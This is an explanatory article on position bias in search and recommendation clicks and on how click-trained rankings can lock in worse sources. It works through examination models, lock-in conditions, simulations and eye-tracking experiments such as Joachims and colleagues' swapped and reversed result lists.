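# Position bias in user clicks and self-reinforcing rankings of online information sources

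## Position bias and rankings that learn from clicks

Position bias is the tendency of an item to get more clicks when it appears higher in a list. It occurs in web search, online shops, news feeds and lists of recommended reading. Many of these services also use clicks to order the list, on the reasonable assumption that people click what they find useful. A source at the top can then get extra clicks because of its position, and those clicks can keep it there.

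Researchers have studied this kind of feedback since the early 2000s, first in links between web pages and later in clicks. Much of their work bears on how much worse a top-ranked source can be than the sources below it and still keep its place. A ranking that learns from clicks does little harm if the top source can be only slightly worse, since that source is still nearly the best one. But if it can be much worse, the order in which people find medical advice or news may depend more on an accidental early lead than on merit.

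### One query through the loop

Suppose a parent asks a search engine whether Covid-19 vaccines are safe for children. The engine ranks ten sources, perhaps including a public health agency, two newspapers and a parenting site, and the parent looks mostly at the top ones. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 3,196 people in the United States Covid-19 queries, some of them on this subject, with the accurate results in random order. Participants clicked more on higher results, even though they had to scroll to the bottom of the page before continuing. They did not rate the higher results as more trustworthy.

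The usual model splits a click into two parts. In the simple form that Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, adopt, a user clicks a result if she examines it and finds it relevant. The examination probability is the chance that a user looks at whatever stands in a given position, and it depends on the position alone. Relevance belongs to the source: averaged over users, it is the chance that someone who has examined the result wants it. So:

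chance of a click = examination probability of the position × relevance of the source

A page can be relevant in this sense and still be inaccurate. Many worried parents may click a page with a frightening headline and bad evidence. The model also simplifies how people read. Someone looking up one known website has less reason to keep reading down the results than someone weighing a medical decision, so *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets the strength of the bias vary by query.

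Some invented figures show what the formula implies. Say that users examine the first position with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The parenting site has a relevance of 0.30 and the health agency, the better source, has 0.45. A thousand parents then produce these clicks:

| Order of the two sources | Clicks on the parenting site | Clicks on the health agency |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting site first, agency second | 240 | 180 |
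| Agency first, parenting site second | 120 | 360 |

The engine records the clicks. A common summary is the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the engine showed it. With the parenting site on top, the rates are 24% and 18%, and an engineer who took them for relevance would conclude that the wrong site was more relevant. *Position bias in features* (2024) proves that the expected click-through rate equals relevance times the probability that a user examines the item, so it falls short of relevance wherever users sometimes fail to look. The rates can put sources in the wrong order because a source low in the list loses more than one near the top. If every source had the same shortfall, the order would still be right.

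The engine then updates the order. A popularity-based ranking places items higher the more clicks they have received. Other rankings have used different measures of popularity. Reddit used to order comments by upvotes, and Google Scholar used to order articles by citations (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019, *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*). In the model of Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019, *The Few-get-richer*), users arrive one at a time, and the algorithm updates the ranking after each click, before the next user sees it. Other systems update in batches. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues at the online retailer Zalando (2024, *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*) describe a cycle in which engineers train a ranking model on past interactions, deploy it, and train its successor on the interactions it helped to produce.

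The next parent therefore finds the parenting site on top again, with 240 clicks to the agency's 180. If the engine had happened to start with the agency on top, the agency would have stayed there, even with the same sources and users. On these figures, the agency could rise from second place only if it were more than twice as relevant as the parenting site.

Rich-get-richer dynamics are a process in which an item's lead grows because it is ahead. Lock-in is a state in which an item keeps its rank because of its past rank, even when a better item is available. The first can occur without the second. If the agency leads, its lead still grows, but no better source is ranked below it. Authors also differ over what counts as a growing lead. In the example, the parenting site's margin widens by 60 clicks with every thousand parents, while the ratio between the two sources' chances of a click stays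 at four to three. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) would not count this as "rich-get-richer" because it reserves the term for cases where the ratio itself rises over time. Its model produces such cases only when users' attention to rank is strong enough. Lock-in requires only that the top source keep getting more clicks than the better one below, even if the ratio doesn't rise. How easily that happens depends on the gap in quality and the steepness of the bias.

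In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) had people look up vaccination on secretly altered search engines. In the larger of two experiments, the mix of results ranged from only pro-vaccination pages to only anti-vaccination pages. Participants who got more anti-vaccination pages knew less about vaccines afterwards and feared side effects more. Because the experiment varied which pages the engine offered, it is evidence that the choice of sources matters, but it did not measure position bias.

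### Three effects that resemble position bias

The top result in a list can draw the most clicks without any position bias, because a competent engine puts good results first and people click good results. In the second row of the table, the agency gets three times as many clicks as the parenting site, but only part of that gap comes from its position. The position ratio, meaning how many times more clicks the same item gets in one position than in a lower one, is 2. The agency is also 1.5 times as relevant, and the two factors multiply to 3. Attributing the whole gap to position would overstate position bias by half. Williams-Ceci and colleagues put their results in random order so that rank would not depend on quality. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) used shuffling on live services that recommend academic papers, and the top positions drew extra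 clicks there too.

People also copy others in a group, even against their own judgement, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call conformity bias in their survey of the field, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. They cite a study in which people's ratings were distributed differently once they had seen public opinion. Unlike position bias, copying requires a visible sign of what others did, such as a vote count or an average score. Search results pages usually show no click counts. On a site that shows votes and also sorts by them, both biases favour the same items, and an experiment that changes the counts and the order together cannot show how much each contributes. Hiding the counts would stop the copying but leave the position bias unchanged.

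An eleventh page on vaccine safety that the engine leaves off the list gets no clicks from that query, however good it is. Chen and colleagues call the resulting distortion exposure bias, and point out that a missing click can mean either that the user did not want the item or that the user did not know of it. Position bias creates a milder version of this ambiguity for items low on the list, which is easier to correct. If engineers know how likely users are to examine each position, they can use inverse propensity weighting, which divides the clicks at each position by that probability. In the example, 240 divided by 0.8 is 300 and 180 divided by 0.4 is 450, which restores the true order of the parenting site and the agency. No reweighting of the click record can correct for the eleventh page's absence, because its examination probability is zero and it has no clicks.

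Papers use the term "position bias" in different senses. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), it means that users are more likely to click higher results, whereas in *Beyond Exposure* (2026), it means that they are less likely to examine results further down the list. The click-based meaning is broader because it includes trust bias, the extra clicks a high result gets from users who believe the system ranks well, even after they have looked at the alternatives.

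### Popularity in links and popularity in clicks

The first research on self-reinforcing rankings was about links. In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) focused on PageRank, the measure on which Google built its early ranking. PageRank treats a link from one page to another as a sign of interest. Each page's score is divided equally among its outgoing links, and a page's score is roughly the sum of the shares it receives from the pages that link to it. A link from a major portal therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure personal page.

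A loop can also form through links, though less directly. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) describes how this happens. Someone writing a new web page uses a search engine to look for related material, and the engine returns an already popular page near the top. The writer links to that page, which raises its popularity in the engine's next calculation. Cho and Roy worried about the pages left out of this process, especially good new ones that nobody had yet had a chance to find.

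Click-based popularity differs from link-based popularity in who contributes to it. Only people who publish on the web and take the trouble can add links, while every searcher adds clicks without meaning to. PageRank also gives a page one score for all queries, whereas an engine can count clicks separately for each query. Google's Navboost signal measures how often users clicked a particular document for a particular query over the latest 13 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the litigation over Google's search business. A click therefore eventually stops counting in Navboost, whereas a link counts for as long as it stays on the page.

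Large engines use both kinds of evidence. Google's public page *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists links from prominent websites among the signs of quality, and aggregated data on users' interactions among the signs of relevance. Notes of a second call, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), describe links, the words in a document and clicks as three separate basic signals. They add that Google's engineers do not class links as user data. A 2004 finding about links is therefore weak evidence about clicks today, since in the same engine the link loop could be weak and the click loop strong, or the reverse.

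### Two conditions, two kinds of evidence

A ranking reinforces itself through clicks only if position changes clicks and clicks change position. Either condition can hold without the other.

Randomly ordering search results is the cleanest way to test whether position changes what people click, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues did this with vaccine pages. Their experiments cannot show a feedback loop, because no participant's click altered what the next participant saw. On a search engine that ignored clicks, position bias would still send readers to the wrong source when the order was bad, but their clicks would not reinforce that order.

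Outsiders can rarely inspect the software that determines whether clicks change an item's position, so some researchers build their own. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) used a news list in which each participant's clicks raised the popularity of the chosen items and so rearranged the list for later participants. Such an experiment can show how a feedback loop affects a ranking, but not whether any commercial engine contains one, because the researchers designed the list so that clicks would change position.

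Evidence that a search engine records clicks does not show that its rankings reinforce themselves, because the engine can correct for position bias. The notes of the Nayak call describe an early Google signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often the engine showed it. Google found that link position biased the measure. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer developed a modified version that takes position into account. How far such a correction weakens the feedback between rankings and clicks depends on how well the engineers have estimated the bias.

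A ranking that learns from clicks corrects itself if position does not affect clicks. If every parent in the example examined both sources, the agency would get 450 clicks per thousand parents and the parenting site 300, so the agency would soon overtake the parenting site even if the site had a modest early lead.

Even when both conditions hold, their combined effect has to be tested separately. Fortunato and colleagues estimated how a page's rank depends on the number of links to it, and how its clicks depend on its rank. Together, the two relations implied that a site's traffic should rise more than in proportion to its links, but in the traffic data they collected, it rose less than in proportion. They attributed the discrepancy to search queries. Most queries match only a small fraction of the web, so a page that ranks low among all pages can still rank first among the matches.

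## Mathematical models of when an early lead lasts

Suppose a search engine orders two sources by their total clicks so far, and the worse source happens to be on top. The worse source has a relevance, which modellers usually call quality, of 0.4, and the better one has a quality of 0.5. Every user examines the first position, and half of them examine the second. The worse source then gets 0.40 clicks per user, and the better one gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The worse source's lead grows by 15 clicks with every hundred users, so it stays on top.

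If 90% of users examine the second position and nothing else changes, the better source gets 0.45 clicks per user from second place, against 0.40 for its rival. It gains five clicks on the rival with every hundred users, so a lead of 100 clicks lasts for about 2,000 users. The better source then moves to the top and stays there, getting 0.50 clicks per user against 0.36.

### The lock-in rule

The worse source keeps its lead, on average, if it collects clicks faster from the first position than the better source does from the second:

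examination of first place × worse quality > examination of second place × better quality

Dividing both sides by the examination of second place and by the worse quality gives:

examination of first place ÷ examination of second place > better quality ÷ worse quality

In this model, a worse incumbent can hold its place when the position ratio (the left side) exceeds the quality ratio (the right side). The quality ratio in the example is 1.25. The position ratio is 2 when half of users examine the second position, which meets the condition, and 1.11 when 90% do, which does not.

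The rule also gives how much worse an incumbent can be than the source below it and still keep its lead. With a position ratio of 2, the incumbent needs to be only slightly more than half as good, while with a ratio of 1.11 it has to be at least 90% as good.

These are averages, and chance matters while the totals are small. When the worse source is on top and half of users examine the second position, 30% of users click only the worse source and 15% click only the better one. The rest click both or neither, which leaves the gap unchanged. The worse source's lead is therefore twice as likely to grow by one click as to shrink by one. By a standard result on random walks, a lead of one click has a one-in-two chance of ever disappearing, and a lead of ten clicks has a chance of about one in a thousand.

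Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, apply the same reasoning to two equally appealing items. If users click the first position more often than the second, the items eventually stop swapping places, and each is equally likely to end up on top. Without this bias, they keep swapping forever.

Higher quality makes an early lead more likely to last. In the example, a one-click lead for the better source has only a one-in-four chance of disappearing. But position bias is strong enough that if the two sources start level and the engine breaks ties at random, the worse source still ends up permanently on top in about 33% of cases.

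### Longer lists can protect worse sources

Analytis and colleagues proved that, for any number of sources, the ranking eventually stops changing with probability one under two assumptions. The first is that click totals follow a random process in which each source's chance of a click depends on the current ranking but not on the size of any source's lead. The second is, roughly, that the better source of any pair gains clicks faster on average whenever it ranks higher. The second assumption holds under the examination model as long as users are more likely to examine higher positions.

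The proof works with one pair of sources at a time. Whenever the better source moves ahead, its lead tends to grow, so the probability that it never falls behind again is at least some fixed positive number. For the pair to keep swapping forever, the better source would have to lose its lead infinitely many times, which has probability zero. A list has finitely many pairs, so the whole order settles.

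The ranking does not have to settle in order of quality. An order can be final only if it gives each source more expected clicks than the source directly below it, because with equal expected clicks the gap between the two would eventually return to zero. If every source always has some chance of gaining on all the others, any order that meets this requirement can emerge from any starting point, though the probability may be tiny. An early lead changes how likely each final order is but does not rule any of them out.

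A hypothetical list of three sources shows how many final orders are possible. Sources A, B and C have qualities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and users examine the first, second and third positions with probabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5.

| Order from the top | Clicks per 1,000 users, from the top | Can the order last? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 500, 280, 150 | Yes |
| A, C, B | 500, 210, 200 | Yes |
| B, A, C | 400, 350, 150 | Yes |
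| C, B, A | 300, 280, 250 | Yes |
| B, C, A | 400, 210, 250 | No, A passes C |
| C, A, B | 300, 350, 200 | No, A passes C |

Four of the six orders can last, including the exact reverse of the order by quality. C could not stay first with A directly below it, because A is 1.67 times as good and the position ratio between first and second place is only 1.43. But with B in between, A stays in third place, and the position ratio between first and third place is 2. A bad source can therefore stay at the top if a mediocre one separates it from a better one. In a long list, how much worse the top source can be depends on how far down the better source is, and the position ratio between first and tenth place may be far larger than the ratio between neighbours.

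The theorem does not give the probability of each final order or the number of users needed to reach it. Analytis and colleagues show that it applies beyond the simple examination model, to cases where the chance of examining a link depends on which links are above it, as when people read down the list and stop at the first satisfactory result. They argue that the same framework applies to engines that combine popularity with other signals in a single score.

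### When the size of the lead matters

In the models so far, a source that is one click ahead gets the same benefit from first place as a source that is a million clicks ahead. The economists Fabrizio Germano and Francesco Sobbrio drop this assumption in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*. Their search engine gives each website a weight, and the weights add up to one. A user chooses a site with a probability proportional to the appeal of its content times its weight to the power alpha. Alpha measures how strongly users respond to the ranking, and when it is zero they ignore the ranking. After each user, the engine moves the weights slightly towards that user's choice probabilities.

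Suppose two sites have equally appealing content and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If alpha is 1, the leader gets 60% of clicks, so the ratio of the two weights stays the same. If alpha is 2, the squared weights are 0.36 and 0.16, and the leader gets about 69% of clicks. Its weight then rises towards 0.69, which raises its share of the next user's attention. If alpha is 0.5, the leader gets about 55% of clicks, and its lead shrinks.

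Germano and Sobbrio prove this pattern for websites that report the same thing. When alpha is below 1, the sites end up with equal traffic wherever they started. When alpha is above 1, the ratio between them grows with every user, and traffic concentrates on the sites that the engine initially ranked highest.

A leading site that is worse than its rival needs a larger early lead to stay ahead. If all users find the trailing site 1.25 times as appealing and alpha is 2, the leader pulls away only if its weight is more than 1.25 times its rival's, or about 56% of the total. It would win from a starting share of 60% but lose from 52%. With alpha at 1 or below, no early lead is large enough for the worse site to win. Lock-in in this model therefore requires both strong attention to rank and a large enough early lead.

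A similar threshold appears in a model of online shopping. In *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015), consumers try a product before deciding whether to buy it, and they see a popularity signal equal to its market share raised to a power r. If the shop keeps the products in fixed positions and r is between 0 and 1, market shares converge to a single outcome that depends only on quality. If r is above 1, the outcome is unpredictable, and in many cases one product takes the whole market. The similar threshold supports the mathematics more than any claim about position bias, because popularity here affects shoppers through a visible signal rather than the order of the list.

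Alpha is hard to determine for a real search engine because it describes how users respond to a score, and a results page normally shows them only an order. The lock-in rule describes such pages more closely. It requires no threshold on alpha because first place gives the same advantage however narrow the lead.

### Possible is not the same as likely

A ranking that would sustain itself may still rarely arise. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated a market of competing items, such as songs or news articles, to find out when ranking by popularity helps. Each item had a fixed quality drawn at random between 0 and 1, and all items started equally popular. At each step, a simulated user either chose by popularity, with higher-ranked items more likely to be chosen, or chose by quality and ignored the ranking. The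 researchers varied how often users chose by popularity and how strongly those choices favoured top-ranked items. They ran every combination 1,000 times, with a million selections in each run.

The average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67 when no picks are based on popularity and about 0.50, no better than choosing at random, when all of them are. It is highest when about 40% of picks are based on popularity and the chance of picking an item this way is inversely proportional to its popularity rank, so that the first item gets twice as many of these picks as the second and ten times as many as the tenth. The quality-based picks bring good items to the top, and the popularity-based picks then send more users to them.

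When an item's chance of a popularity-based pick fell with the square of its rank, so that first place got four times as many of these picks as second, the simulated market settled too early on a ranking that came from random differences among the first picks. Average quality stopped improving at a lower level. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that popularity and quality often still correlated well across the whole list, because items that missed the top early on got only quality-based picks and so fell into the right order among themselves. The mistakes were at the top of the list, where they affected the most users.

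Their best mixture would still allow severe lock-in. In a market of 100 items, a worthless item that reached first place would get about 8% of all picks, while even a perfect item in second place would get about 5%, so the worthless item would stay first. But it is unlikely to reach the top, because most users ignore the ranking and almost never choose a worthless item. The lock-in rule identifies which bad orders can last, but how often they occur depends on how much independent judgement goes into the early clicks.

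### What lock-in costs users

In the two-source example, a hundred users find 65 relevant results when the worse source is on top and 70 when the better one is. Lock-in of the worse source therefore means five fewer useful clicks per hundred users for as long as that order lasts.

Tennenholtz and colleagues measure such losses as regret, the shortfall in users' total benefit compared with the best possible ranking policy. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to the number of users, so the average loss per user does not shrink as more users arrive. It is sublinear if the ranker learns well enough for the average loss to shrink towards zero.

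In one model, a user sees a short list and selects at most one item. The chance of selecting an item rises with the sum of its quality, a bonus for its position and a bonus for its popularity. The popularity bonus grows, up to a ceiling, as more people select the item. The benefit from a selection depends only on the item's quality, and the ranker's only data are people's selections.

A ranker that orders items by past selections can do badly even if users do not care about popularity. The paper shows two simulated runs of such a ranker. In both, the items that gathered early selections stayed at the top, but these were good items in the lucky run and poor items in the unlucky one. The same policy can therefore produce either outcome, though two runs cannot show how common each is.

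If users are also drawn to popular items, no ranking algorithm can solve every case. For example, one item might have a quality of 0.1 and a popularity bonus that tops out at 0.9, while another has a quality of −0.1 and a bonus that tops out at 1.1. Once both bonuses reach their maximum, each item totals 1.0, so users pick them equally often and further clicks cannot reveal which is better. Tennenholtz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that every ranking algorithm has linear regret in at least one such problem. They assume that the ranker is given the size of the position bias, so position bias does not cause this result.

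If quality and popularity vary independently enough from user to user, a ranker can tell them apart by exploring, which means deliberately showing items whose quality is still uncertain. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the regret, or total loss, of such a ranker grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users means about ten times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per user. In their simulations, which used artificial users and items, the ranker also had lower regret than a version that never explored and a version that did not account for users' taste for popular items.

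*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that position bias increases the expected number of purchases in a trial-offer market when products are ranked by quality, because it directs people to the best ones. The best product eventually takes the whole market, whatever happened early on. To rank products this way, a shop needs a measure of quality other than raw popularity.

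### Simulated recommender loops

The models above have a few parameters and one list. Other researchers have simulated the whole cycle of recommending, recording choices and retraining, starting from real data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the early months of data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining each recommender every month on the choices it had influenced.

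The simulated customers bought as many items each day as the real ones had. For each purchase, a customer either took an item from a personal list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The share of purchases that came from recommendations, called the adoption rate, varied from 0 to 100% across the simulations. Popularity also influenced independent choices, because 40% of the options came from the most popular items overall, while 40% came from the customer's own favourites and 20% from items new to that customer.

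On the Amazon data, heavier use of recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. For the recommender with the largest effect, the coefficient was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. With the same recommender, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher when customers followed recommendations 80% of the time than when they did so 20% of the time, while purchases of an electrical outlet were 86% lower.

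The effect depended heavily on the algorithm and the market. One older method, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, also sent buyers to less popular products. On Last.fm, concentration changed little, and the top tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them. Concentration grew more slowly as the simulations went on, which suggests that the loop's effect levels off before a few items account for all purchases or plays. An earlier study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), likewise found that most recommenders concentrated purchases on a small set of items.

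These simulations show that retraining on past choices can concentrate demand even when every user gets a different list, but they are weaker evidence about lock-in than the Gini figures may suggest. They contain no independent measure of quality, so they cannot show whether the items that gained were worse than the ones that lost. They also have no position bias in the strict sense, because a simulated customer picks from the 20 recommendations according to the recommender's scores, not each item's position on the screen.

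### Changing the assumptions

Most of these models give each source a quality that never changes, but articles go out of date. In the two-source example with a position ratio of 2, an incumbent that starts at 0.4 keeps gaining on its rival until its quality falls below 0.25, and its accumulated clicks keep it ahead for some time after that. Counting only recent clicks, as Google's Navboost does, limits how long this lasts but does not change the 0.25 threshold. Popularity can also raise quality. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that a successful provider may have more money and practice, and so make better items. An accidental lead could then become a deserved one, although smaller providers might give up before they could improve.

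Nematzadeh and colleagues assume that all items start level and that none arrive later, which favours good items. A newcomer to a ranking by total clicks starts with none. Suppose the worse source in the example has been alone on the page for 10,000 users and has collected 4,000 clicks when the better source arrives. Even if 90% of users examine the second position, the newcomer closes the gap by only five clicks per hundred users, so it needs about 80,000 users to catch up. The lock-in rule counts this as a win for the better source, but people may lose interest in the topic long before then. Germano and Sobbrio also expect new sites to take little traffic from established ones, because new sites start with a low rank. Cho and Roy modelled the delay for new web pages directly, using links instead of clicks.

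A single ranking cannot suit customers who want different things. *Market Segmentation in Online Platforms* (2015) examines a market with several types of customer. If the shop ranks products by their average quality, one product still predictably takes over, but showing customers what is popular no longer always helps. Simulations in the paper suggest that the market works better if each type of customer gets its own ranking and popularity signal.

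Separate lists are a disadvantage when everyone is looking for the same answer. Germano and Sobbrio contrast choosing a restaurant, where tastes differ, with deciding whether to vaccinate a child. On a question like vaccination, one group's clicks can help another group find accurate sites, and personalised rankings remove that help. The lock-in rule also still applies within each list, so early accidents can distort each of several lists instead of just one.

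Germano and Sobbrio assume that people favour high-ranked sites without inferring anything from the ranking. They also sketch the opposite case, in which users know how the engine works and can watch the ranking change. Such users could work out what earlier users believed and, if there were enough of them, learn the right answer. Few people searching for medical advice could do this. A more realistic change to the model would be to assume that users trust the ranking. This trust bias increases the position ratio and lets even worse incumbents survive.

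A related problem arises if popularity makes a source more useful. Analytis and colleagues give the example of social networking apps, whose rank may partly indicate how useful they are. The leader could then keep part of its advantage even after an engine corrects its click counts for differences in attention.

In the examination model, a user decides whether to click one source without comparing it with the others. Comparison favours quality, and if everyone compared both sources in the two-source example, the better one would win from either position. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) finds that letting shoppers sample several products before they decide whether to buy makes up for some of the weaknesses of ranking by popularity. In the model in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022), each user considers a limited number of items,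 and popular ones are more likely to be among them. Whether the most popular items are also the best depends on how many items users compare and how strongly popularity affects which ones they see. The position ratio therefore depends on how far down people look before they click, and whether they compare the results or take the first one that seems good enough.

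## Eye-tracking and laboratory tests of why people click the top results

Eye-tracking can show whether someone who clicked the top result had looked at the others first. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students who were using Google to answer ten questions. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students chose their own queries, and a program removed the advertisements from the results pages.

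In the first phase, 34 students saw results in Google's own order, and the researchers obtained usable eye recordings from 29 of them. These students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. Their attention fell faster from the third result onward and dropped again around the sixth or seventh, where they had to scroll. Below that point, rank had less effect on what they looked at.

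Most students read from the top down, but many stopped early. When they clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time and at the third only 30% of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

### Swapping the top two results

In a second phase, Joachims and colleagues changed the order of the results to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. They recruited 22 students and got usable eye recordings from 16. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that the order had been changed. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked from its title and summary.

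The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Which result the judges preferred | Normal order: clicks on first, second | Swapped order: clicks on first, second |
|---|---|---|
| The one in first place | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| The one in second place | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |
| Neither | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |

Position appeared to affect which result people clicked. Across the two conditions, the better result got 34 of 36 clicks when it was first but only 9 of 24 when it was second.

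When the judges rated the two results equally, the first got 20 clicks and the second got 4. This suggests a position ratio of 5. Under the lock-in rule, a result could then stay on top even if it were only slightly more than a fifth as good as the one below it. But with only 24 clicks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 20. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the clicks as independent when they came from at most 22 students.

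The 2005 paper attributes the extra clicks to trust in Google and calls this effect trust bias. But the counts in the table include students who clicked the first result without looking at the second, so they are better evidence of position bias in general than of trust bias in the narrower sense used here. A longer account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), concludes that position influences clicks and offers trust only as a conjecture.

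Clicks can still be informative if a search engine treats them as comparisons between results. When a student clicked the third result and skipped the second, Joachims and colleagues inferred that the third was more relevant. In the first phase, these inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. This method never counts a click on the top result as evidence for that result, so it cannot reinforce the existing order the way counting clicks does.

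### Turning the whole list upside down

The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had clicked by position alone, and moved to about 8.3 in a list of ten if they had clicked the same results wherever those results appeared. The actual figure is about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3, so relevance mattered, but position mattered more.

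Students with reversed lists also looked at more results and clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. The results they clicked were slightly worse by the judges' ranking. A result's chance of a click therefore depends partly on what else is on the page, which the simple formula of examination times relevance leaves out.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran a similar test in Dublin. Thirty science students answered 16 computing questions using an imitation of Google that sometimes reversed the order of the results. The result Google ranked first got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list but only 10% when it was at the bottom. The result Google ranked tenth got 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. Fourteen other students, who saw the results in random order, largely agreed with Google about which were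 best.

In the reversed lists, the worst of ten results got four times as many first clicks as the best. An engine that ranked by these clicks would have kept the worst result on top. Keane and colleagues likewise warned that engines could overpromote a page that happened to be popular early.

A better-known paper, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues' *In Google we trust* (2007), also compared normal, swapped and reversed lists. Students favoured higher results even when the summaries were less relevant. They examined the worse lists more closely but were still less successful at the tasks. The paper probably does not independently confirm the 2005 findings, because the two papers share several authors and The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) reported 22 students and ten questions, the same numbers as the second phase of the 2005 study.

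A German replication, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018), found different results. It tested 25 students in 2016 with the same three result orders and ten new tasks about Hamburg and Germany. Students with reversed lists spent 38 seconds on each results page, compared with 17 seconds for those with the normal order. The result Google ranked first got about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown last.

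The researchers also compared the influence of position and relevance using F values, which are higher when a factor explains more of the variation relative to chance. Position had the higher value for where students looked (7.5 against 3.6 for relevance), while relevance had a much higher value for clicks (33.7 against 8.3 for position). Position still had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but an engine that ranked by these clicks would have corrected both the swapped and the reversed lists, because the best result drew the most clicks in each.

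The two reversal experiments therefore support opposite conclusions about lock-in, and several differences between them could explain this. Many of the German students were studying library and information management and may have learned to search carefully. Some of their tasks were to find a particular homepage, which is easy to recognise in a list. They also rated the results' relevance themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage, but a student who has just found the answer on a page is likely to rate that page highly, which would exaggerate the influence of relevance.

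With about eight students in each condition, one unusually thorough reader can noticeably change the average. Samples this small can show a large effect, as the swapped pairs do, but cannot measure its size precisely. They also cannot show that people trusted Google less in 2016 than in the 2000s, because the students, tasks and source of the relevance ratings had changed too.

### Lists and grids

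Most questions in these experiments had one right answer. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, used a medical decision instead. They asked 80 German students to advise a fictitious friend with Bechterew's disease, an inflammatory disease of the spine, about two competing treatments. For each treatment, students had four minutes and nine search results to choose from, including pages from health authorities, companies and internet forums. Another group of students had already ranked the results by how trustworthy they looked.

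Half the participants saw an ordinary list and half saw a three-by-three grid. Within each half, some saw the most trustworthy results first and others saw them last. The table shows the average number of results that participants opened per page, out of three in each category.

| Layout and order | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| List, most trustworthy first | 2.53 | 0.93 |
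| List, most trustworthy last | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| Grid, most trustworthy first | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Grid, most trustworthy last | 2.28 | 1.28 |

In the list, moving the most trustworthy results from top to bottom reduced their visits by about 40%. They then got barely more visits than the least trustworthy results at the top, so the advantage of position almost cancelled the difference in trustworthiness. The order also affected what people learned. Students who saw the most trustworthy results at the bottom later gave an average of 4.0 arguments from those pages, compared with 5.9 for students who saw them at the top.

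In the grid, the order of the results made no statistically significant difference to any of these measures. Kammerer and Gerjets suggest that people could not tell where the ranking began or whether there was one. Most students' eyes followed neither the rows nor the columns. If users learned that the best result was always at the top left, the grid's benefit might disappear.

Arranging results in a grid does not always remove position bias. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) cites eye-tracking studies of regular grids in which people looked mostly along the top and down the left side, much as they do in lists. In the irregular grids of image search, people favoured the middle. The nine-cell result may therefore not hold for a page with dozens of items.

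### Effort, trust and inference

Looking at another result takes time, so people may take the first one that seems good enough. Keane and colleagues prefer this explanation, known as satisficing. When they reversed the list, the students in their study sometimes went to the bottom to find a good result, which they would not have done if they simply trusted the order. Keane and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which position bias appeared even when the results were plain text lists.

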